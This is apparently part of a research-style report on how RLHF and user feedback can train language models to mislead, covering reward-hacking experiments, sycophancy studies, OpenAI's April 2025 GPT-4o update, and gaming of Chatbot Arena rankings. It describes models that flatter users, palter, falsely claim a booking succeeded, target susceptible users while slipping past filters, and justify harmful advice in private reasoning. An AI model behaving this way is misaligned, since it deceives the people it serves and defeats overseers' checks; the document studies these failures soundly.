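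To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the score rises, and that no longer happened. The newer model or the new instructions had stopped the fall, but the researchers didn't test which. Under the broader definition, which requires only that the score rise without the work improving, a policy stuck near chance could still be hacking its reward.

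Their rerun covers only one of the three experiments and didn't involve human judges, so we don't know how convincing people would find the 28% of answers that were still wrong. If judges accepted 70% of them, as they did in the original experiment, about 20% of all answers would be wrong but accepted, compared with roughly 35% after the original training and 22% before it. RLHF would then have slightly reduced the number of errors that got past the judges, even if each remaining error was more convincing.

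The programming experiment has milder problems. About a third of the puzzle descriptions were too long for the policy's input and lost their endings. Programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they wrote in their December 2025 online version that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

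### A flaw in the experiment or the problem it studies?

That online version includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the largest laboratories can. They also defend hiding the passage from the reward model, arguing that this simulates realistic supervision because people with limited time can't check a long passage for every answer.

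They call the flaws in the reward models an intrinsic part of the design, and describe the work as a "model organism", meaning a model in which researchers create a problem in order to study it. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, because they never told the policy to deceive anyone, showed it examples of deception or directly rewarded deception.

The original paper contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier experiments that used flawed rewards on purpose. It doesn't mention that the passages were shortened or that the reward model couldn't see them. The critics have the better case on whether the reading experiments used *ordinary* RLHF, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about long documents would not normally hide most of each document from it.

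But the reply's point about the reward model is fair. An experiment on hard-to-evaluate tasks needs a judge who often can't tell good work from bad, and Chandna and colleagues made the task easier to evaluate by giving the reward model the passage. Their result shows that RLHF can improve accuracy when the training signal contains enough information about what is correct, which is compatible with the concern that RLHF may fail on tasks that are hard to evaluate.

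Hiding the passage from the *policy* is harder to justify. The concern about advanced AI is that the model will have more information than its judge, but in the reading experiments neither the policy nor the reward model had enough. The most informative experiment would give the full passage to the policy and hide it from the reward model. The policy could then learn to answer correctly, and researchers could see whether it did or only learned to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues hid all but the opening of the passage from both, while Chandna and colleagues either restored it to both or hid it from both again.

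The programming experiment comes closer to this. The policy usually had the information it needed, because most puzzle descriptions fit into its input, but two easy tests revealed little about whether the program worked. Correctness barely improved, and the false positive rate rose by 18 points. This is the strongest part of the original evidence, though it comes from ten judges, and the reward came from a rule that imitated human testing, not from a reward model trained on human verdicts.

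Still, in the reading experiments, arguments that scored well in training, where the reward models couldn't check the facts, also fooled human judges who had the passage and could check some of them. No simulation could have shown this. Chandna and colleagues didn't test or refute the finding. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and think the risk is plausible for future models, but they doubt that these experiments reveal much about how often models learn to do so in standard training.

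### A shop assistant that knows the answer

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models that know more than the people they serve. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues varied whether the table listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent or left it out.

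They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction:

| What the assistant's table says | Claims the feature is present, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A model trained this way is slightly more likely to recommend good products, but customers learn much less from its recommendations because it also recommends most bad products.

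The assistant might have misread the table, so Liang and colleagues also estimated what it took to be true. They asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to each statement. With $y = 1$ if it told the customer that the statement was true and $y = 0$ if it told them it was false, they defined a "bullshit index" as

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. (A consistent liar would also score 0, since lies depend on the truth too.) After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs about the products had not deteriorated much, but they had less influence on what it told customers.

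Misleading language also became more common. Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, rose by 58 percentage points in the shop. It rose by only about 8 points on a broader set of 2,400 conversations covering 100 kinds of assistant, so the increase in the shop seems to be unusually large.

Models did most of the grading. A language model classified the assistant's claims about the products, and OpenAI's o3-mini identified the misleading language. Liang and colleagues compared o3-mini's labels with people's labels in two studies of 1,200 and 300 participants. The model agreed with the majority of participants 70–90% of the time, but the participants agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. This low agreement matters less for the table above, because the shop's records show whether a product has the feature.

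The study is therefore good evidence that training for satisfaction can make a model disregard facts it has, but weaker evidence about ordinary graders. A customer who hasn't yet received the product is a poor judge of advice about it, and Chandna and colleagues stress that user feedback differs from feedback from the annotators developers hire to compare answers.

### Do graders prefer to hear that the user is right?

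Hired annotators can have biases. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five AI assistants of the time often gave in to users. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user said the answer didn't seem right. To see whether human feedback was partly responsible, they took 15,000 human comparisons and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although any single feature changed the probability by at most about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

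They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, which may partly reflect a preference for answers that include an explanation. When the correction also came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

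People who compared the explained correction with the false answer also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They also couldn't look anything up. The false answers were exceptionally persuasive because a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 versions of each and a reward model selected the best. The experiment shows how well people judge highly persuasive sycophantic answers, but not whether RLHF trains models to write them.

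Sharma and colleagues got mixed results on that question. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed. Using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy, though using a version of that model prompted to value truthfulness reduced them more.

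Agreeing with a user is often correct, but the 2023 analysis of preferences didn't separate justified agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that distinction in three collections of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

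This weakens the idea that annotators generally reward flattery, but there were exceptions. When the user made an unsound claim about morality or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3 points in the data from Sharma's study. In the third collection, which sampled annotators from five countries to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the *less* agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a collection in which agreement is mostly deserved could teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

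### Experiments with real readers in 2026

A newer experiment supports the finding that what fools a model can also fool people. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), researchers trained a model to write abstracts for medical grant proposals that a second model would mistake for real ones, while also training the second model to spot the fakes. The abstracts fooled human experts 44% of the time before this training and 55% afterwards. The later abstracts cited made-up preliminary findings to motivate their hypotheses. But this wasn't ordinary RLHF, because the model was explicitly trained to pass its work off as human, and the experts judged authenticity rather than scientific merit.

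Training a model directly to influence people doesn't always increase its influence. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to keep the penny. They trained a small open model in stages, first on conspiracy websites, which made it willing to write persuasive text at all, and then on examples of persuasive arguments. In the last stage, they trained it on pairs of arguments where one had changed readers' minds much more than the other.

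In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, the examples made the model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, while the preference pairs added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. A preference signal based on real changes of opinion therefore did not automatically make this one small model better at manipulation. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study can't show whether readers became worse at spotting errors. It also used a fixed set of arguments that the model had not written, whereas Wen's policies kept generating new arguments and being scored on them, which gave them more opportunity to discover what worked.

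## What happens when users' reactions become the training signal or the contest?

Wen's team paid its judges extra for correct verdicts, but a chatbot's users earn nothing for judging an answer accurately, and developers rarely check whether their judgments are right. Even so, developers can train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users' votes between two answers can decide a model's place in a public ranking.

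Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why companies want to train on users' reactions. This feedback is free and arrives continuously, pleasing users is good for business, and a model can learn what suits each person.

A user's reaction is weak evidence of quality. People rate travel advice before they travel, so they don't yet know whether it was good. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good probably hopes to hear yes, while a hired annotator has no stake in the plan. Users also can't always see what the model did before it replied. When they give a thumbs-up, they are rating a single answer, so a user who gets a flattering answer has no candid one to compare it with.

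### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

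OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

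Users' reactions can outweigh the primary training signal even when that signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer scores $0.7 - 0.1w$ and the flattering one $0.5 + 0.4w$. Training favours the flattering answer once $w$ exceeds 0.4.

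The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report any tests that removed one change at a time. The clicks probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers, and usage, so it could miss much the same problems as the new training signal. Casper and colleagues had warned of this.

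Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked it. The company had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

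By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a poor personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

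Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal advice that people come to regret, but it is less likely to reveal errors they never discover. In this case, the change affected so many conversations that it was obvious within days. A model that flattered only a few people would be much harder to notice.

### Learning which users to flatter

Williams and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested whether training on users' reactions could produce such a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, and the researchers labelled conversations with especially good reactions as thumbs-up and those with especially bad reactions as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

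They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
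| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model showed almost none of the harmful behaviour at first, except in some of the advice conversations, but learned it within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many real people would value hard truths. They made only some users susceptible and described them to the model as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to target them even when the researchers didn't describe them as gullible.

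A worked example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98% of users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of sound advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 79.0% approval, and giving everyone encouragement earns 21.4%. A model that encourages only the susceptible 2% and gives everyone else sound advice earns 80.2%, the highest of the three. A developer comparing this model with one that gives everyone sound advice would see approval rise by about one percentage point and would probably consider it an improvement.

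A user's messages and history can reveal what that person wants to hear, which makes users easier to exploit in this respect than paid judges. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general.

As the first of two safeguards, Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from existing safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, since models trained on users' reactions often scored about the same as before, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

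The other safeguard had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The four versions tested included one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned to steer people away from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather, and the filter often missed this.

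The researchers also let a trained model reason in private before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation. A developer looking for openly malicious reasoning would usually have found none.

The researchers did not use real people because repeated rounds of deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. Their experiments show that training can lead a model to identify a small group whose reactions reward harm, but they don't measure how many real users react that way.

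### Votes between anonymous answers

Users' reactions also decide public contests between models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Its organisers have since published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores.

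The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. Its ratings use a scale like the one in chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, while a lead of 10 means winning about 51%.

Visitors choose their own questions, so a developer can't simply train a model to memorise the answers. But nobody checks whether the winning answer was right, so a model can win votes with false claims. A high rating can reflect better work, but a developer can also raise it by adapting the model to voters' tastes, or by testing many versions and publishing only the highest-rated one. Each of these three problems needs a different remedy.

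### Adapting to what voters like

In August 2024 the organisers tried to separate style from substance in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added four features of an answer to the rating formula: its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z$ is the difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters care about each feature, then

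$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z).$$

Each difference was measured relative to the two answers' total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models were equally strong, being one unit longer on the normalised scale would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When the organisers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so lists seem to win votes largely because answers with lists tend to be longer.

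After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But longer answers may also be better. If a model wins because it explains its reasoning, the correction can count part of that advantage as style. The organisers acknowledged that they would need randomised trials to separate the effects of style and quality.

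Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to tone and emoji. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Once the organisers adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

That experimental version had caused a dispute in April 2025. Willison recorded that when Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The version people could download was different. The organisers said, in a statement Willison also quoted, that Meta should have made it clearer that the contest entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to update their policies.

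The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the organisers entered the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, but the evidence suggests that the experimental one was adapted to voters' tastes. It doesn't show that this version got more facts wrong. Meta's main fault was to advertise the experimental version's rating while releasing a different model.

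Developers can also learn voters' tastes from the contest's own data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. On a set of difficult Arena prompts, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time with no Arena data in the mixture, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, so the Arena data didn't make it more knowledgeable in general.

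The organisers objected that a language model had picked the winners in this experiment, so it didn't measure performance with human voters. That is a fair reason for caution about the size of the effect, but Singh and colleagues noted that results on these prompts had closely matched Arena's human rankings in the past. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a company with access to one month's prompts could prepare for some of the next month's.

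Access to that data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. The organisers replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and accused the paper of leaving many of them out. But Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Including those brings their total for open models to 38.6%, close to the organisers' figure.

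### Publishing only the best score

Singh and colleagues also examined how developers privately tested models before release. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. A developer could test many variants, release its favourite and leave the other scores unpublished.

This can inflate a rating even if all the variants are equally good, because every rating depends partly on luck. If $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$ are the measured ratings of $N$ variants, then

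$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The organisers pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. Both sides are right, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

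They disagreed more about how much a developer could gain. One passage in the paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while another puts it at about 50 points for 20. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

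A rough calculation gives a result between these figures. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical variants, and each rating has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, similar to the margins in the test with two copies. The best rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the winner then collects nine times as many new votes, the early votes make up only a tenth of the total, and the excess shrinks to about 2 points. The organisers are therefore right that this advantage fades, but the developer may have announced the high score before it does.

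Real variants usually differ, however. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. If voters prefer one variant, its lead will persist as new votes come in. The organisers welcomed this, saying that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But the variant with the most votes is the best only if voters can recognise good work. Otherwise, a developer that picks the winning variant, much as best-of-n sampling picks the top-scoring answer, will select for voters' mistakes along with their good judgements.

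The two sides also disputed whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed privilege and found no academic laboratory using it. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had models in the ranking. The organisers, who had helped Cohere test nine model variants, replied that they had published their testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for.

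Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The organisers planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the organisers would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score inflated by luck, but not one inflated by choosing a variant for its style.

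### Winning votes with false claims

Votes alone don't show whether a voter was expressing a legitimate preference or making a mistake. Someone who picks a friendly answer may just like friendliness. Voting for an answer with a made-up fact is a mistake, unless the voter knew and didn't mind.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings on several qualities, including accuracy, instead of one overall verdict improved the ratings that language models gave, especially on accuracy. It didn't significantly improve the ratings from crowd workers. Rating accuracy separately doesn't help much if people don't know which answer is accurate.

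The style correction can't solve this problem either, because it doesn't measure truth. A wrong date in a short, plain answer doesn't lower a model's score unless the voter notices it. Developers can also fit reward models to Arena votes, as Wen and colleagues did, which can carry such mistakes into training.

### Contests in late 2026

Chatbot Arena is now a company called Arena, which sells businesses and AI developers detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. By June 2026, these sales were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena therefore depends partly on companies whose models it ranks, and those companies can buy more detailed information about what its voters like.

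Votes now barely separate the leading models. In the first week of September, Claude Fable 5 led the main ranking with 1507 points, two ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and within the margin of error, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). All of the top ten had at least 1492 points. A 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, so visitors would choose the first-place model over the tenth only slightly more than half the time. The ranking can't show whether the models are about equally good at what visitors ask for or visitors are unable to see the differences.

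Competitors have tried other ways to collect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a contest inside people's ordinary chats that encourages them to continue with the model they preferred. This gives users some reason to choose carefully, because they may have to work with the winner. Scale AI also corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Another site, Yupp, attracted more than 1.3 million users and sold evaluations to some AI laboratories, but IT之家 reported in June 2026 that Yupp had closed at the end of March because it couldn't find enough demand.

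In October 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking, which covers whether a model takes actions the user didn't ask for, misattributes statements or facts, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary results. Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's October report, although Fable 5 had led Arena's vote-based ranking a month earlier.

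## What does a good judgement cost, and what is lost by buying cheaper ones?

Users' clicks and votes cost a developer almost nothing, while a judgement from someone qualified to check difficult work can cost hundreds of dollars. Casper and colleagues warn that tight budgets push companies towards free feedback from users, which can be biased or deliberately poisoned. Developers who pay for feedback still have to choose between many cheap judgements and a few good ones.

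### What sets the price

Suppose $k$ judges look at each item, each takes $h$ hours and earns $w$ dollars an hour, and the company that recruits them keeps a share $m$ of what the developer pays. The cost per item is then

$$C = \frac{k\,h\,w}{1-m}.$$

The factors multiply, and a harder task tends to raise several of them together. It needs a rarer expert, which raises $w$, and often produces a longer output, which raises $h$. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes to read once, before any checking. Experts may also disagree more, which raises $k$. If two experts judge each item and a third settles disagreements, as in *QEDBENCH*, a disagreement rate of 29%, like the one in *GDPval*, means paying for 2.29 judgements per item on average.

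In the 2017 backflip study, contractors usually needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips. The professionals in *GDPval* needed more than an hour to compare two pieces of work. If the contractors earned $20 an hour and the professionals $110, one comparison would cost about 2 cents in the backflip study and at least $110 in *GDPval*, roughly 5,000 times as much. Most of that gap comes from time, which differs by a factor of about 900, while wages differ by a factor of 5.5.

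Wages have risen too, at least at the top. In October 2026 recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports an average of $110 at Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, and cautions that advertisements don't show how common the best-paid work is.

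Other figures suggest such high pay is rare. In interviews with data workers, published by Australia's ADM+S Centre, a researcher found that some highly qualified people in rich countries earned A$400–800 an hour. Most interviewees did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and typically earned A$6 a day or less.

Price is also a poor guide to quality. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a pay comparison published by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed advertised rates of $300 an hour at one recruiter and $24 at another for work in law, medicine and finance. Some of that gap may reflect different tasks or qualifications, but a developer can't assume that a more expensive judge makes fewer mistakes.

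### What developers spend

Mercor hires professionals as contractors to produce training data and assess models. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About $560 million of that (91%) came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June.

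Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, a developer pays about $600 for an hour of work by a lawyer who is paid $400.

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, little more than an hour's pay at the October average. The figures come from different months, but they suggest that many contractors get only a few paid hours.

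These sums cover more than judgements, since contractors also write tasks, sample answers and documents for imaginary companies. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. Their figure also covers more than judgements.

Zhu and Kang added up the estimated revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. They compared the total with publicly reported computing costs for top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The computing figure covers only the final training runs, and adding the cost of earlier experiments and of building data centres could reverse the result. The labelling figure includes work for any customer and any model, but excludes labelling that developers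 do in-house.

They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor, which started from almost nothing. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates than growth in the whole market. Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so 88-fold growth would mean the whole market was worth only tens of millions of dollars in 2023.

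Their two case studies assume a price of $100 per training example. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed 600 examples and $360 of computing, so the examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. For MiniMax-M1, a larger reasoning model, the examples would have cost 28 times as much as the computing, but only if people, rather than another model, had labelled its roughly 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 an example, the data would cost about 17 times as much as the computing for SkyRL-SQL and 3 times as much for MiniMax-M1. This makes it plausible that human work is a major cost of training, but the figure of 3.1 is rough, covers one year, and depends heavily on what counts as computing.

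### Spending a million dollars

With $1 million, a developer could buy about 333,000 quick judgements at $3 each. The same money would buy 1,250 two-hour reviews at $400 an hour, or about 830 if the developer also paid a recruiter's margin like Mercor's.

If the judges' errors are random, accuracy and quantity can substitute for each other. Count a right verdict as +1 and a wrong one as −1. A judge who is right with probability $p$ then averages $2p-1$, which is the signal. The noise in the average of $n$ verdicts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many verdicts to stand out equally well. The information from $n$ judgements therefore grows roughly as

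$$I \approx n\,(2p-1)^2.$$

| | Quick judgements | Expert reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price each | $3 | $800 |
| Number for $1 million | 333,000 | 1,250 |
| Assumed accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Information each, $(2p-1)^2$ | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Total information | 13,300 | 800 |

One expert review that is right 90% of the time provides as much information as about 16 quick judgements that are right 60% of the time. But the expert review costs 267 times as much as a quick judgement, so quick judgements provide about 17 times as much information for the same money. They would still match expert reviews if they were right only 52.5% of the time.

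The formula is an approximation that suits a reward model learning a general pattern from many different items. If the aim is instead to settle one particular comparison by majority vote, it takes about 40 judges who are each right 60% of the time to match a single judge who is right 90% of the time. The 40 quick judgements are still cheaper, at $120 against $800 for the single judge.

Developers can estimate $(2p-1)^2$ without an answer key, because it equals $2a-1$ when two judges err independently and agree at rate $a$. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63–77% from three early RLHF projects, which would put the information per judgement between 0.26 and 0.54. If those annotators' errors were independent, they were apparently much more accurate than the 60% judges in the table.

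In the formula by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, the achievable gain in quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If we treat the totals in the table as numbers of comparisons, 17 times as much information raises the achievable gain by only about 19%. But 1,250 expert reviews might be too few to train a reward model, because in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

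Cheap judgements are the better choice when ordinary people can usually recognise the better answer and don't all make the same mistakes. This is probably true of most choices between a clear and a muddled explanation of something familiar. If the judges are only guessing, $2p-1$ is zero and collecting more judgements doesn't help.

The formula doesn't show systematic errors, which don't average out. Judges who are right 40% of the time also score 0.04, because squaring removes the minus sign. On questions where the crowd shares a mistake, one expert's judgement is more useful than all 333,000 quick ones.

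Buying both expert and quick judgements can show where this happens. Suppose the developer spends $160,000 on 200 expert reviews and the remaining $840,000 on 280,000 quick judgements, including several of each item that the experts review. If 50 of the 200 items involve tax law, and the crowd's majority contradicts the expert on 35 of them, the developer knows not to rely on the crowd for tax law. This works only if the experts are right and the sample includes the kind of item that the crowd gets wrong. Casper and colleagues mention choosing items on which the reward model is uncertain, but say that these uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. A reward model that has learned a mistake the raters share may be very confident about it.

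### Getting more from each judgement

A single choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, whether the judge spent three seconds on it or two hours. For an $800 review, that is very little. Casper and colleagues compare several other forms of feedback, which the birthday puzzle can illustrate:

| Form | What a judge might record | What it demands | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
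| Comparison | "23" is better than "183" | Reading both answers | Doesn't record how much better |
| Score | "183" gets 2 out of 10 | Deciding what each number means | Judges use the scale differently, and the order of the items affects them |
| Label | "Factual error" | Picking a category | The right category may not be on the list |
| Correction | A new answer with the right calculation | Being able to do the task | Slow, and only as good as the judge's own work |
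| Written comment | "Count pairs of people, not people" | Explaining the problem | Hard to turn into a training score |

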